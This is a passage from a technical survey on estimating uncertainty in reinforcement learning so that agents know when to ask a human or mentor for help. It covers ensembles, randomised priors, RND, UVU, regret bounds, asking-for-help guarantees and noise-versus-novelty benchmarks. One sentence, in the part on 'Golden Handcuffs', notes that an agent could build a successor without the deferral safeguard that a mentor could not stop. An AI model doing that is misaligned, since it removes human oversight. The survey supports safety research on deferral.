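In their 2018 paper on randomised prior functions, Osband and colleagues add to each ensemble member a second network whose random weights stay fixed during training. The member's prediction is the sum of the two networks' outputs. Training adjusts the original network until the sum fits the data, so members agree where there is plenty of data. Elsewhere, the fixed networks differ, and training has not adjusted the trainable ones to cancel the difference. In the environment where every reward is zero, members with these priors can still disagree about the unexplored room.

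In linear regression with Gaussian noise, this procedure is exactly Bayesian. Suppose that y = θ·x plus noise of variance σ², and that the prior belief about each component of θ has mean 0 and variance v. One draw from the correct posterior takes three operations:

1. Draw a random weight vector θ̃ from the prior.
2. Add fresh noise of variance σ² to every observed y.
3. Find the correction θ that minimises Σ(noisy y − (θ̃ + θ)·x)² + (σ²/v)·‖θ‖², and return θ̃ + θ.

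A single observation of y = 10 at x = 1, with σ² = v = 1, shows why this works. The minimum lies at θ = (noisy y − θ̃)/2, so the member's final weight is (noisy y + θ̃)/2. Over many members, this weight has mean 5 and variance (1 + 1)/4 = 0.5, the same as Bayes' rule gives. After n observations at x = 1, the variance is 1/(n + 1), so 99 observations reduce it to 0.01. Here the added noise makes the variance depend on the number of visits, which initialisation alone does not do.

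The linear case also shows how an ideal score behaves in new situations. Suppose every input has two features. If all the data have features (1, 0), the variance at (0, 1) stays at 1 no matter how much data the agent collects. If the agent has instead seen (1, 0) and (0, 1) a thousand times each, the variance at (1, 1) is only about 0.002, even though the agent has never seen that input, because its value is the sum of two well-known parts. A detector that counts visits would flag (1, 1) as new. Osband and colleagues make this objection to count-based bonuses, which measure how rare a state is, not how uncertain its value is.

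For neural networks the equivalence is only approximate, and the engineer has to choose the size of the random part. In the unexplored direction, the variance equals v, so doubling v doubles the variance even though the agent has learned nothing new. A threshold set for one prior is therefore not valid for another.

Monte Carlo dropout is meant to give similar information from a single network. Dropout switches off a random subset of units at each training step. The Monte Carlo version also does this when the network is in use, and takes the spread of the outputs as uncertainty. Osband and colleagues prove that this spread is the same whether the network trains on one copy of a dataset or many. The loss is an average over the data, so duplicating the data changes neither the loss nor the weights that minimize it. For example, a network with one weight w might output w half the time and 0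 the other half, when dropout switches it off. If the reward is always 10, the expected loss is ½(10 − w)² + ½·10², which is lowest at w = 10. The outputs are then 0 and 10 with equal probability, so their standard deviation is 5 however many times the reward has been observed.

Osband and colleagues call their lemma "somewhat contrived". Later versions of dropout that tune the dropout rate from data do better, though without a guarantee of how fast the spread shrinks. The lemma also doesn't rule out that dropout produces a larger spread in unfamiliar states, which might be enough to rank them. But a deferral rule based on this spread could keep asking for help in a state where nothing remains to learn.

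### Posterior sampling draws one candidate at a time

Thompson sampling is the oldest form of posterior sampling. Because the agent acts on random draws from its beliefs, it occasionally tries an action that is probably bad but might be excellent. As evidence accumulates, the draws cluster around the truth and this exploration stops.

In sequential decisions, an agent that draws a new sample at every step may set out for an unexplored area and turn back a moment later. Posterior sampling for reinforcement learning (PSRL) therefore draws an entire model of the environment, including the rewards and the probabilities of moving between states. It follows the best policy for that model for a whole episode before updating its beliefs and drawing again. Osband and colleagues (2016) illustrate the difference with a chain of N states that has a large reward at the far end. For agents that don't plan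 their exploration over several steps, they give a lower bound of 99 + 2^(N−11) episodes on the expected learning time, which is more than a million for N = 31. Bootstrapped DQN succeeded on long chains, but a version that switched heads at every step did not.

PSRL has to solve a complete model for each draw, which is usually impossible in large environments. Randomised least-squares value iteration (RLSVI) avoids this by sampling a value function directly. It estimates a linear value function by regression, as in the example above, but with the target r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) in place of y. It adds noise to these targets and uses a random prior, so each regression produces a different plausible value function. Bootstrapped DQN with randomised priors is the neural-network version of RLSVI.

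Other approximations try to avoid storing K networks. An epistemic neural network takes a random number or vector z as an extra input, and each z selects one plausible value function. Chenreddy and Delage use such networks in place of an ensemble and note that an ordinary ensemble is the special case in which z is the index of an ensemble member. Langevin methods add random noise to each gradient step, so the weights keep moving among settings that fit the data instead of converging to one.

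*Exploration via Epistemic Value Estimation* (Schmitt, Shawe-Taylor and van Hasselt, 2023) presents epistemic value estimation, which trains one network and then places a Gaussian distribution around its weights, much like the Laplace approximation. The covariance is the inverse Fisher information, divided by the number of observations n. Fisher information measures how tightly the data constrain each weight. The simplest version treats each weight separately and records f, the average squared gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to that weight. The weight's standard deviation is then 1/√(n·f). After 10,000 observations, a weight with f = 1 has a standard deviation of 0.01, while a weight that the data barely constrain, with f = 0.0001, has a standard deviation of 1. In states whose values depend on such poorly constrained weights, predictions vary widely from one sample of the weights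 to the next.

Schmitt and colleagues' example agent adds a small constant ε to f to avoid dividing by zero, which works against deferral. A weight that matters only in an unvisited region has f = 0, so its standard deviation is proportional to 1/√(n·ε). Since n counts all experience, the apparent uncertainty about that region halves each time the agent's total experience quadruples, even if all of it comes from elsewhere. A prior with fixed variance would not have this effect. Schmitt and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks don't satisfy all the assumptions of the theorem behind their Gaussian. Their agent matched bootstrapped DQN on a hard exploration benchmark, but that benchmark rewards trying new actions and doesn't test for this fault.

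Most of these methods are ensembles under another name, or become ensembles once the agent takes several draws.

| Method | One draw | Relation to an ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| PSRL | A complete model of the environment | K draws make an ensemble of models |
| RLSVI | A linear value function fitted to noisy targets | K separate fits make an ensemble |
| Bootstrapped DQN, with or without priors | One head | Is an ensemble |
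| Epistemic neural network | The value function selected by z | Is an ensemble if z has only K possible values |
| Epistemic value estimation | Weights near those of one trained network | K draws make an ensemble of close neighbours |
| Langevin methods | The weights at one moment of noisy training | Weights saved at K moments make an ensemble |

A single draw gives the agent an action but no measure of uncertainty. A bootstrapped DQN agent that follows head 7 can enter a state where its heads' value estimates differ widely without detecting the difference, because it uses only head 7. To decide whether to ask for help, the agent has to compare many draws in the current state.

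The designer must also decide whether to measure the spread of the value estimates or disagreement about the best action. Suppose ten heads assign turning left values from 20 to 60, and each assigns turning right a value 5 lower. The variance is large, but all ten heads rank left higher, so advice could change the action only if every head is wrong. The variance would trigger a request for help, while the share of heads that rank a different action highest would be zero.

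Overestimating uncertainty is also a bigger problem for deferral than for exploration. According to Osband and colleagues, bootstrapped DQN should explore well as long as its heads are at least as spread out as the correct posterior. Extra spread only makes an exploring agent try more things, but it makes a deferring agent ask for help needlessly, so an estimate can be good enough for efficient exploration and still be unsuitable for deferral.

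### Novelty now and uncertainty about what follows

The return from an action can be uncertain even when the data contain that action. *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties* (Zanger, Weltevrede and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a chain of states in which the recorded data contain only action a. The policy being evaluated takes a in states 1 and 2 but b in state 3. The next step from state 1 is known from the data, but the policy's return from state 1 is unknown because it depends on the outcome of b two steps later.

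Random network distillation (RND) measures only the novelty of the current input. It trains a predictor network on inputs from the agent's experience to reproduce the outputs of a target network with fixed random weights. The score is the squared difference between the two networks' outputs, which is small on familiar inputs and usually larger elsewhere. In the chain, RND with state-action inputs gives a low score to a in states 1 and 2 and a high score to b in state 3. If the input is the state alone, all the scores are low, because state 3 itself is familiar.

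In *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference*, Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved that for infinitely wide networks, half of RND's expected squared error equals the variance of an ensemble trained on the same inputs. They also showed that an ordinary ensemble without a suitable prior is not a Bayesian posterior, and designed a different target for RND that produces posterior samples.

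Their result also shows how noisy small ensembles are. An RND model with K outputs behaves like an ensemble of K + 1 networks. Both estimate the variance of an infinite ensemble, and the estimate has a relative standard deviation of √(2/K), which is 100% for three networks, 47% for ten and 6% for an RND model with 512 outputs. In a given state, three networks have about a one in ten chance of showing less than a tenth of the infinite ensemble's variance. A deferral rule that relies on three networks will therefore miss some unfamiliar states purely because of the networks' random initial weights.

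The uncertainty Bellman equation carries local uncertainty back to earlier states:

u(s, a) = ν(s, a) + γ² · E[u(s′, a′)]

Here ν is the local uncertainty about the action, such as an RND score, and u is an upper bound on the variance of the action's value. The discount factor is squared because u is a variance. If ν is 9 for b in state 3 and zero elsewhere, and γ = 0.7, then u is 9 in state 3, 4.41 in state 2 and 2.16 in state 1.

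Zanger and colleagues point out that a neural network usually learns u only from transitions in the data, so its training never includes the local uncertainty of b in state 3. The network has to extrapolate u there, and the result can be low. One remedy is to add the local score directly to the network's output, so that it counts even for actions without data. It is also an open question how tight the upper bound is.

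Universal value-function uncertainties (UVU), the method that Zanger and colleagues propose, keeps RND's two networks but changes what the learner has to reproduce. The fixed network g assigns a random number to every state and action, and the method treats these numbers as Q-values. It then computes the reward that would make them correct:

synthetic reward = g(s, a) − γ · g(s′, a′)

The learner u trains on this reward by ordinary temporal-difference learning, and the policy under study chooses a′. If the data cover everything the policy does, u recovers g; otherwise the two differ. The score is their squared difference.

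In the chain, let g be 2 for a in state 1, 1 for a in state 2 and 3 for b in state 3, with γ = 0.7. Suppose u for b in state 3 starts at 0 and training never updates it. The synthetic reward for the step from state 2 is 1 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.1, and u in state 2 becomes −1.1 + 0.7 × 0 = −1.1. For the step from state 1, the reward is 2 − 0.7 × 1 = 1.3, and u becomes 1.3 + 0.7 × (−1.1) = 0.53.

| | Fixed value g | Learned value u | Squared difference |
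|---|---|---|---|
| Action a in state 1 | 2 | 0.53 | 2.16 |
| Action a in state 2 | 1 | −1.1 | 4.41 |
| Action b in state 3 | 3 | 0 | 9 |

The last column matches the uncertainty Bellman equation, but it needs neither a supplied local uncertainty nor a separate network trained to pass that uncertainty back. For the policy that always takes a, the data cover the chain to its end, u equals g everywhere, and all the differences are zero. The networks also receive a description of the policy, so the same state can have a high score under one policy and a low score under another.

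Zanger and colleagues proved that half of UVU's expected squared error equals the variance of an ensemble of Q-networks trained on the same transitions. The theorem requires:

- infinitely wide networks of identical architecture, with independent random initial weights;
- a fixed dataset and a fixed policy for each description;
- training to convergence on all the data at once, in infinitesimally small steps;
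- a condition on the kernel and the transitions that guarantees that temporal-difference learning converges, which it does not always do in practice.

The UVU experiments broke several of these conditions by using ordinary networks, small batches of data and a policy that changed during training, yet UVU declined unsuitable tasks about as well as an ensemble of 35. The theorem's result therefore seems to hold up when some of its conditions are not met. But the theorem equates UVU's uncertainty estimate with ensemble variance, not with the agent's actual error. Wherever ensemble variance is misleading, as it can be between clusters of training data, an ideal UVU model's estimate is misleading in the same way, although it takes less computation.

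Neither kind of score is always better for deferral. A score for the whole plan gives a warning in state 1, two steps early, which helps a person who needs time to take over. If the agent cannot recover after reaching state 3, that warning may be essential. But if the agent can simply stop in state 3 and ask there, asking in state 1 is premature, since the plan may change before the agent reaches state 3. The warning also weakens with distance. With γ = 0.9, an unknown ten steps ahead contributes only 12% of its variance to the present score, so a fixed threshold may miss a serious problem many steps ahead.

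### What regret bounds leave out

Several of these methods have mathematical guarantees, mostly on regret, the reward an agent loses while learning compared with the best possible policy. In an environment with |S| states and |A| actions, the expected regret of RLSVI over T steps grows no faster than √(|S|·|A|·T), apart from constants and logarithms. Ignoring those factors, if |S|·|A| = 100, the bound is 1,000 after 10,000 steps and 10,000 after a million, so the bound on average loss per step falls from 0.1 to 0.01. RLSVI could not achieve this if its sampled value functions ignored important gaps in the agent's knowledge, so the bound is evidence that they represent those gaps.

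The evidence applies to one environment that stays the same while the agent learns. PSRL's classic guarantee also averages over environments drawn from the agent's own prior, so it depends on the prior being right. Neither bound covers how the spread behaves after the environment changes. Suppose state A, after 1,000 visits, begins to give a reward of −1,000 instead of a positive one. When the agent next arrives, the standard error is still 1.6, because the posterior describes the old reward. Similarly, if an agent's models allow only for stationary obstacles, every model it draws will predict that a moving obstacle will stay where it is.

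Regret bounds also permit any single mistake. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) observe in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that nearly all of them assume the agent can recover from every error or is reset periodically. Their "Heaven or Hell" problem shows why this assumption is needed. One of two untried actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing distinguishes them in advance. Even a perfect uncertainty estimate would be equally high for both, so the agent would still have to guess. Some analyses avoid the problem by comparing the agent only with what is still achievable from its current state, which means they count an agent in Hell as successful from then on.

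### Guarantees for an agent that may ask

The problem becomes solvable if the agent can ask a mentor who knows which door is which. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) worked out when an agent can rely on a mentor without asking all the time. At each step the agent sees an input x and either acts or asks. If it asks, it learns what the mentor would do and does the same. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the product of these probabilities is the chance of getting through the whole run. Small risks matter much more in a product than in a sum. An agent whose actions are each 99.9% safe has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps. Regret is the mentor's chance of survival minus the agent's. The agent never observes the probabilities and learns only from the mentor's answers.

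The central assumption, called local generalisation, is that if the agent copies in situation x what the mentor did in situation x′, the probability of avoiding catastrophe differs from what the mentor's own choice at x would give by at most L times the distance between x and x′. With L = 0.1 and a distance of 0.05, copying lowers that probability by at most half a percentage point.

Even with this assumption, Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, an agent whose share of requests falls to zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided. Their construction divides the interval from 0 to 1 into many small sections and independently chooses which of two actions is right in each, so an answer in one section reveals nothing about the others. With 10,000 sections, a million steps, 1,000 requests and L = 1, the requests cover at most a tenth of the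 sections. In the rest, the agent is wrong half the time, or on about 450,000 steps. Each error adds on average only 0.000025 to the risk of catastrophe, because the two actions are almost equally safe near the edges of a section and differ only slightly in the middle. Over all these errors, the chance of avoiding catastrophe falls to about one in 77,000.

The positive result needs the mentor's behaviour to be simple enough to learn. Formally, the mentor's policy must belong to a known class for which ordinary learning without catastrophes is possible. For some classes, the inputs must also not concentrate too heavily on particular points. The algorithm then has two parts:

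1. It keeps a weight for each candidate policy. At random moments it asks the mentor and lowers the weights of policies that would have acted differently. At other times it picks a policy at random according to the weights, and this policy proposes an action.
2. Before acting, it looks for the nearest earlier input at which the mentor took that same action. If that input is too far away, it asks.

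The weights keep mistakes rare, and the distance check limits the harm from each one. Both the regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help go to zero as the run gets longer. Plaut and colleagues deliberately avoided a Bayesian posterior because it would require a prior that includes the true environment and a computation that is often infeasible. Unlike most novelty scores, their distance check depends on the proposed action. The agent still asks for help at a junction it knows well if it is about to turn left and the mentor has only ever turned right near there.

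The bound on requests rises steeply with n, the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Ignoring other factors, it grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), where T is the number of steps. Over a million steps, this is 100,000 requests for n = 1 but about 720,000 for n = 10. A camera image has thousands of dimensions, so the guarantee is of little use for an agent that works from raw images unless something first compresses them into a few relevant numbers.

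This compression brings back the difficulties of the other methods. Plaut and colleagues suggest that an ordinary OOD detector could supply the distances. The guarantee then holds only if situations that the detector places close together call for similar actions. Two camera images, one showing a green light and the other a red one, may differ by only a few pixels. With pixel distance, local generalisation would then hold only with an L so large that the bound becomes useless.

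The 2024 guarantee covers new kinds of input, and in one version an adversary may choose them, so it handles a form of distribution shift that regret bounds for a fixed environment do not. But the mentor's policy has to stay fixed, and the correct action for a given input must stay much the same. A mirrored camera violates this, because a view that used to require a left turn now requires a right turn. The view's distance to earlier examples is zero, so the agent turns left without asking for help.

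In 2025, Plaut and colleagues extended the approach to agents that seek high reward as well as safety and whose actions have lasting effects. They prove that the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's while its requests for help become increasingly rare, in environments with infinitely many states, no resets and irreversible errors. The result still relies on the similarity assumption, and the agent learns only to match the mentor, not to surpass them.

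When no mentor is available, an agent may still decline to act. Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, starts with a policy that works well in familiar conditions and behaves unpredictably elsewhere, and lets the agent learn only from inputs close enough to familiar ones that an error cannot be catastrophic. For the case where a mentor is available, *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) proves that an idealised agent will hand over control the first time an event fits a simple description of a catastrophe. No computer can run this agent exactly. The agent could also build a successor that lacks the safeguard, and a mentor who then takes control of the original may be unable to stop the successor.

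## Experiments with noise: can the estimates tell randomness from novelty?

A score that works for deferral should stay low at the familiar coin flip of state A and rise at the unvisited state B. Testing this requires an experiment with both randomness and novelty. Most such experiments come from research on exploration and on reusing past experience, where mistaking noise for novelty wastes training time.

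### Splitting the variance of the return

The law of total variance divides the uncertainty about a return G into two parts:

Var(G) = E_θ[Var(G | θ)] + Var_θ(E[G | θ])

θ is one model that fits the agent's experience, and the subscript marks an average or variance over all such models, weighted by how plausible they are. The first term is the average variance within a model, the randomness that would remain if the agent knew which model was right. The second is the variance of the models' means, which measures epistemic uncertainty. At state A after 1,000 visits, the first term is 2,500 and the second is about 2.5. At state B, they are 0 and 900.

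An ensemble of distributional networks can estimate both terms, because each network predicts a mean and a spread. If three networks predict mean returns of 48, 50 and 52, each with a standard deviation of 50, the aleatoric estimate is 2,500 and the epistemic estimate is 2.7.

Clements and colleagues split the same total differently. Their aleatoric part is the spread of the averaged quantiles, and their epistemic part is the networks' disagreement about each quantile, averaged over the quantiles. Suppose one network predicts a return of 0 or 100 with equal probability and another predicts 40 or 60. Both means are 50, so the law above gives an epistemic part of 0 and an aleatoric part of 1,300. In the quantile version, the networks differ by 40 on both the low and the high outcome, which gives an epistemic part of 400 and an aleatoric part of 900. If a return of 0 means a crash, comparing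 only the means misses the networks' disagreement about whether a crash is possible, which an expert might be able to settle.

### Why a few networks mistake ignorance for chance

Clements and colleagues proved that the variance of one network's quantiles overestimates aleatoric uncertainty on average, as long as the data leave the shape of the predicted distribution uncertain. Suppose an action in an unvisited state always returns 0, and every output of every network misses this value by an independent error with a standard deviation of 10. One network's quantiles then have a variance of about 100, although the return is not random. Averaging the quantiles over K networks reduces this variance to 100/K, and the measured disagreement between networks is 100 − 100/K. Half of the epistemic uncertainty is therefore misclassified as aleatoric with two networks, and a tenth with ten.

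Their correction needs only two networks, A and B. If y_i is a network's i-th quantile, the estimates are

epistemic = ½ · average of (y_i(A) − y_i(B))²

aleatoric = covariance of y_i(A) and y_i(B) across the quantiles

A variance squares each error, so errors always increase it. The covariance multiplies A's error by B's. Independent errors are as likely to have the same sign as opposite signs, so their products average to zero. Any real spread that both networks have learned remains in the covariance. In the example, the two estimates average 100 and 0, which is correct.

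The estimates become precise as the number of quantiles grows if the errors in a network's outputs are independent, but they may not be when the outputs share hidden layers. In a toy problem, a network with 20 outputs and ten units per layer gave poor uncertainty estimates because its outputs were strongly correlated. With 100 units per layer, its estimates came close to those of an ensemble of 20 networks.

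A small gridworld shows how the bias affects an agent's behavior. The agent loses a point per step and gains 10 at the goal. On a ledge, wind has a 5% chance of knocking it off. The path along the ledge returns 4.8 on average, and a detour always returns 4. Two cautious agents, which subtracted a penalty for aleatoric uncertainty, learned to take the detour. The one that used a single network's quantile variance overestimated the randomness elsewhere, took longer to identify the safe path and fell more often than the one that used the covariance.

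Clements and colleagues then tested the epistemic estimate on MinAtar, a set of five simplified Atari games, with ten runs of five million steps per game. Their agent, UA-DQN, explores by Thompson sampling, and the epistemic estimate sets the width of the draws. It clearly outscored QR-DQN, which outscored DQN and bootstrapped DQN. UA-DQN differs from QR-DQN only in how it selects actions, so the estimate must contain useful information. But at the end of training, 10–20% of UA-DQN's actions still differed from the one with the highest estimated value, so an agent that asked for help whenever a draw changed its first choice would still ask that often.

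The estimate also covers uncertainty only one step ahead, because both networks learn from the same targets as the main network. In work on diverse projection ensembles, Zanger and colleagues show that when networks share targets, their disagreement reflects errors relative to those targets rather than to the true return. They add a learned term that carries the uncertainty back to earlier states, much as the uncertainty Bellman equation does.

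### The noisy television

The best-known example of confusing the two uncertainties is a thought experiment from research on curiosity. An agent that earns a bonus for observations it failed to predict finds a television showing random pictures. It can never predict the next picture, so it keeps earning the bonus and never leaves. *Disentangling Uncertainties by Learning Compressed Data Representation* (2025), which proposes a method for separating the two uncertainties in a learned model of the environment, calls states with such irreducible randomness "stochastic traps". An agent that used the same prediction error to decide when to defer would keep asking an expert for help in these states.

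Which kinds of noise register as novelty depends on the signal. The table is for an agent with long experience of two sources of noise. One is a coin that pays a random reward but always looks the same. The other is a screen that shows a new random picture each time and has no effect on reward.

| Signal | Random payout, unchanging view | Fresh random pictures, no effect on reward |
|---|---|---|
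| Error in predicting the next observation | Low | High permanently |
| Temporal-difference error | High permanently | Near zero once the agent ignores the pictures |
| Spread of the return | High permanently | Near zero once the agent ignores the pictures |
| Rarity of the exact view | Low | High permanently |
| Random network distillation | Low | Low only if the predictor generalises to new pictures |
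| Ensemble disagreement about values | Low | Low only if all members learn to ignore the pictures |

An experiment with random rewards therefore says little about how a signal will cope with random images, and the reverse is also true.

In *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay*, Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested how random rewards affect prioritised experience replay, in which an agent stores past transitions and trains most often on those with a large temporal-difference error. In their first test, the agent estimated the average payout of five slot-machine arms. All five paid 2 on average, but the standard deviation ranged from 0.1 to 2.1. Prioritising by temporal-difference error led the agent to train too often on the noisiest arm and too rarely on the least noisy. Prioritising arms with few past updates worked better. Their own rule, UPER, worked better still and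 came close to an ideal rule that used each estimate's true error.

The result held in a gridworld with random rewards near the start and a large, fixed reward at the end. Replay based on temporal-difference error concentrated on the noisy states, while UPER concentrated on the states nearer the end. On 57 Atari games, a ten-member ensemble of quantile networks had a higher median score with UPER than with the usual priorities. The Atari comparison used only three runs per game, but together with the two smaller tests it is good evidence that separating noise from ignorance helps an agent learn.

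UPER gives each transition the priority

½ · ln(1 + E/A)

where A is the aleatoric estimate. E is the ensemble's disagreement plus the squared distance between its average prediction and the observed target. Carrasco-Davis and colleagues added this distance because networks that start out identical, or drift in the same direction, never disagree however wrong they are.

The extra term detects shared errors, but it also includes some noise in E. At state A, every payout lies 50 away from the correct average, so E is 2,500 even when the agent has nothing left to learn. The divisor A is also 2,500, which gives a priority of 0.35. In a quiet, unfamiliar state with E = 900 and A = 1, the priority is 3.4. Dividing by A therefore keeps the coin's priority low, but above zero.

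The formula is less suitable for deferral than for replay. Like the temporal-difference error, the distance to the target is available only after the agent has acted. The priority also measures how much one more sample would teach the agent, which is little if the state is both new and noisy. But an expert who knows the average payout could tell the agent in one answer what would otherwise take hundreds of samples to learn.

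### Four estimators on the same agent

Charpentier and colleagues compared four ways of adding uncertainty estimates to DQN on three standard control tasks: balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole), swinging up a two-link arm (Acrobot) and landing a spacecraft (LunarLander). They ran each method five times with different random seeds.

Two of the methods were Monte Carlo dropout, which makes 80 random passes through one network, and an ensemble of 80 separate networks. Each pass or network predicts a mean and a spread. As in the law of total variance, the epistemic estimate comes from how much the means disagree, and the aleatoric estimate comes from the average predicted spread.

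Deep kernel learning uses a neural network, called an encoder, to compress the state into a short list of numbers. A Gaussian process then predicts each action's value from the similarity between this list and a set of learned reference points. The variance of the prediction returns to a high starting value when the list is far from all the reference points. The method produces only one variance and does not separate uncertainty due to randomness from uncertainty due to novelty.

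An evidential network predicts a distribution over possible distributions of the return. In the version that Charpentier and colleagues used, the posterior network, a density model measures how common the encoded state was in training. This density serves as a pseudo-count n, a stand-in for the amount of relevant experience:

posterior parameters = (n₀ · prior parameters + n · predicted parameters) / (n₀ + n)

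With n₀ = 1 and n = 99, the network's prediction gets 99% of the weight. When n is close to zero, a deliberately vague prior gets nearly all the weight, and epistemic uncertainty is high.

Only the posterior network's epistemic uncertainty fell during training, as it should. The other three estimates rose or failed to settle. The researchers rescaled each curve to run from 0 to 1, so the curves show the direction of change but not its size. Growing Q-values may explain part of the rise. With the researchers' discount factor of 0.99, perfect play in CartPole has a value of about 87 at the start of a run, while an untrained network outputs values near zero. Networks that agree to within a few percent at the end of training can therefore differ by more in absolute terms than they did at the beginning.

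To test novelty detection, Charpentier and colleagues replaced the state with pure Gaussian noise at every step. Deep kernel learning and the posterior network had very high AUROC, while dropout and the ensemble did poorly. Using 10, 20, 40 or 80 networks in the ensemble made little difference. The test should be easy, because a CartPole run ends when the pole tilts by more than 15 degrees (0.26 radians), and about four in five of the random angles exceed that limit. The result is evidence against ordinary ensembles without randomised priors, though ensembles come first in several benchmarks in the next section.

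The methods ranked similarly when the researchers made milder changes, distorting the observed states, the actions or the physics by varying amounts. Deep kernel learning and the posterior network assigned higher uncertainty to most kinds of distortion, but every method had trouble detecting distorted actions. A score computed from the state and the intended action can't show that a motor did something else until the state becomes unusual.

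In recorded LunarLander runs with mildly distorted states, the posterior network's uncertainty rose as the craft drifted from the landing zone, and the craft didn't crash. With strong distortion, uncertainty was much higher, especially as the craft approached the ground before crashing. A deferral rule needs this kind of advance warning, but a few recordings can't show how reliable it is.

The study also tested whether the two estimates contain different information. Agents chose actions by sampling from either the epistemic or the aleatoric distribution. With dropout, ensembles and posterior networks, sampling from the epistemic distribution led to faster learning and better performance than sampling from the aleatoric one under every type of distortion. So even the methods that were poor at detecting novelty separated the two uncertainties to some extent.

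However, the detection test doesn't show whether these estimates distinguish randomness from novelty. All of its noise was new to the agent, so a detector that reacts to any noise would also pass. A full test would include a familiar state with a random reward, where the score should stay low.

### What the evidence in an evidential network measures

Work on supervised learning raises a general objection to evidential methods, which tempers the good results of the posterior network. Suppose a network outputs a belief about a coin's probability of heads and trains on the results of single flips. Its prediction for the next flip depends only on the mean of that belief. A belief concentrated at 0.5 and one spread evenly from 0 to 1 both predict heads with probability one half, so they have the same loss on every flip. The loss therefore can't teach the network the correct width, and the width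 must come from the prior, an added penalty or the design of the network.

One defense of the posterior network is that it takes the pseudo-count from a density model, so it doesn't learn the width from the prediction loss alone. Charpentier and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the encoder, this method and deep kernel learning both assign high uncertainty to an input as its size grows without limit. Random noise far outside the normal range resembles this case, but an unfamiliar pit in the floor may not, because its sensor readings can be of ordinary size and the encoder may map them close to those of a familiar floor.

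A density also reflects a state's share of the observations rather than its true count, because it has to integrate to 1. If the factor that converts the density to the pseudo-count n is fixed, a state that makes up 10 of 100 observations gets the same n as one that makes up 1,000 of 10,000. Experience elsewhere then lowers the pseudo-count of a state that the agent still knows well, and a deferral rule might make the agent ask for help there again.

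Ensembles have a different weakness, which is that their members can agree even where they have no data. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues, 2026) describes a ten-member ensemble trained on a toy problem with several clusters of data, whose members agreed in the gaps between clusters. Adding standard randomised prior functions didn't prevent this, but priors built from random cosine waves did. With these priors, the similarity between two inputs at distance d is exp(−d²/2ℓ²), where the engineer chooses the length ℓ. Similarity is 0.61 at a distance of ℓ and 0.01 at 3ℓ, so ℓ determines how far a situation must be from the data before the agent treats it as unfamiliar.

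The same study found that randomised priors can themselves introduce noise. When a network with a fixed prior g learns Q-values, its trainable part has to fit the real reward plus γ · g(s′, a′) − g(s, a), a difference that has nothing to do with the task. Diaz-Bone and colleagues therefore divide the work between three networks:

1. One learns the average value from rewards alone.
2. Another learns to cancel the prior in visited states and actions, so that whatever remains is a measure of novelty.
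3. A third carries the remaining novelty back to earlier states.

In a simulated cart-pole task, this division improved both the AUROC for unfamiliar states and the correlation between uncertainty and actual value error, across the range of ℓ tested. It also has an advantage in noisy environments, because the last two networks never receive a reward and so a random payout cannot directly inflate their estimate. A television that shows new pictures could still inflate it if the pictures are far apart relative to ℓ.

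### Exploration with distributional ensembles

The largest gains from separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty come from *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu, 2023). Its method, exploration via distributional ensembles (EDE), gives a quantile network several output heads and estimates epistemic uncertainty by how much the heads disagree about each quantile, averaged over the quantiles. While collecting experience, the agent picks the action that maximizes the Q-value plus a multiple of this estimate.

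Jiang and colleagues tested EDE on Procgen, a set of 16 video games in which agents train on some levels and then play others. An agent that can't tell which level it is in may get different returns from the same view. The researchers treat this variation as aleatoric, so it should not attract exploration. EDE's median score on the full range of levels was almost three times that of QR-DQN. Bootstrapped DQN and another ensemble method that doesn't model the distribution of returns did worse than plain DQN, although both explore well on Atari.

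These comparisons change several parts of the agent at once. When the researchers changed only the exploration signal, total uncertainty led to significantly worse test performance than epistemic uncertainty. UA-DQN, which defines epistemic uncertainty the same way but samples networks differently, also did worse than the quantile ensemble, so the quality of the ensemble matters as well as the formula.

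On Crafter, a survival game that generates a new world for every episode, EDE scored 11.7%. Rainbow, a value-based agent that differed from EDE only in how it explored, scored 4.3%, and PPO scored 4.6%. A specialised agent with a much larger network scored 12.1%.

An ensemble's running time depends on how it trains. EDE with five heads ran about 2.4 times slower than QR-DQN because each head learned from its own batch of data. The ten-headed network of Carrasco-Davis and colleagues, whose heads shared a batch, took about 12% longer per iteration than QR-DQN on a GPU and 60% longer on a CPU.

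Success at exploring is only indirect evidence that an uncertainty estimate would work for deferral, partly because exploration can succeed even when the estimates are inaccurate. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their epistemic estimate may still contain some aleatoric uncertainty and point out that even a biased estimate helps an agent explore.

Exploration also compares the uncertainty of actions within one state, while deferral compares a state's uncertainty with a threshold. Suppose the uncertainty estimates for two actions are 30 and 31 at a familiar coin flip, and 1 and 2 in a room the agent has never entered. The difference is 1 in both places, so the estimates affect the choice of action equally and the agent may explore well. But if the agent defers whenever uncertainty exceeds 10, it will ask for help at the coin flip and not in the room.

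## Benchmarks of novelty detection: unfamiliar states, faulty sensors and changed physics

Novelty benchmarks compare a score in familiar conditions with the same score after a change, such as a rearranged task, a faulty sensor or different physics. Deferral needs this comparison. Some benchmarks take the score from the agent's value network. Others use a separate detector that receives the agent's states and actions but not its values, so an engineer can attach it to any kind of agent.

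### Uncertainty in the agent's own values

Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained Q-networks in a grid 12 cells wide and 4 cells high. In training, the agent started in the left half and had to get past a wall to a target in the right half. For the test, the researchers mirrored the task by swapping the two halves.

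The researchers compared four networks. Two used Monte Carlo dropout with ten random passes, one at a fixed dropout rate and one with rates learned from the data. The other two were bootstrapped networks with ten heads, with and without a randomised prior function. Each head trained on a random fifth of the data, so their training data overlapped much less than in the Atari agent whose heads all trained on the same data.

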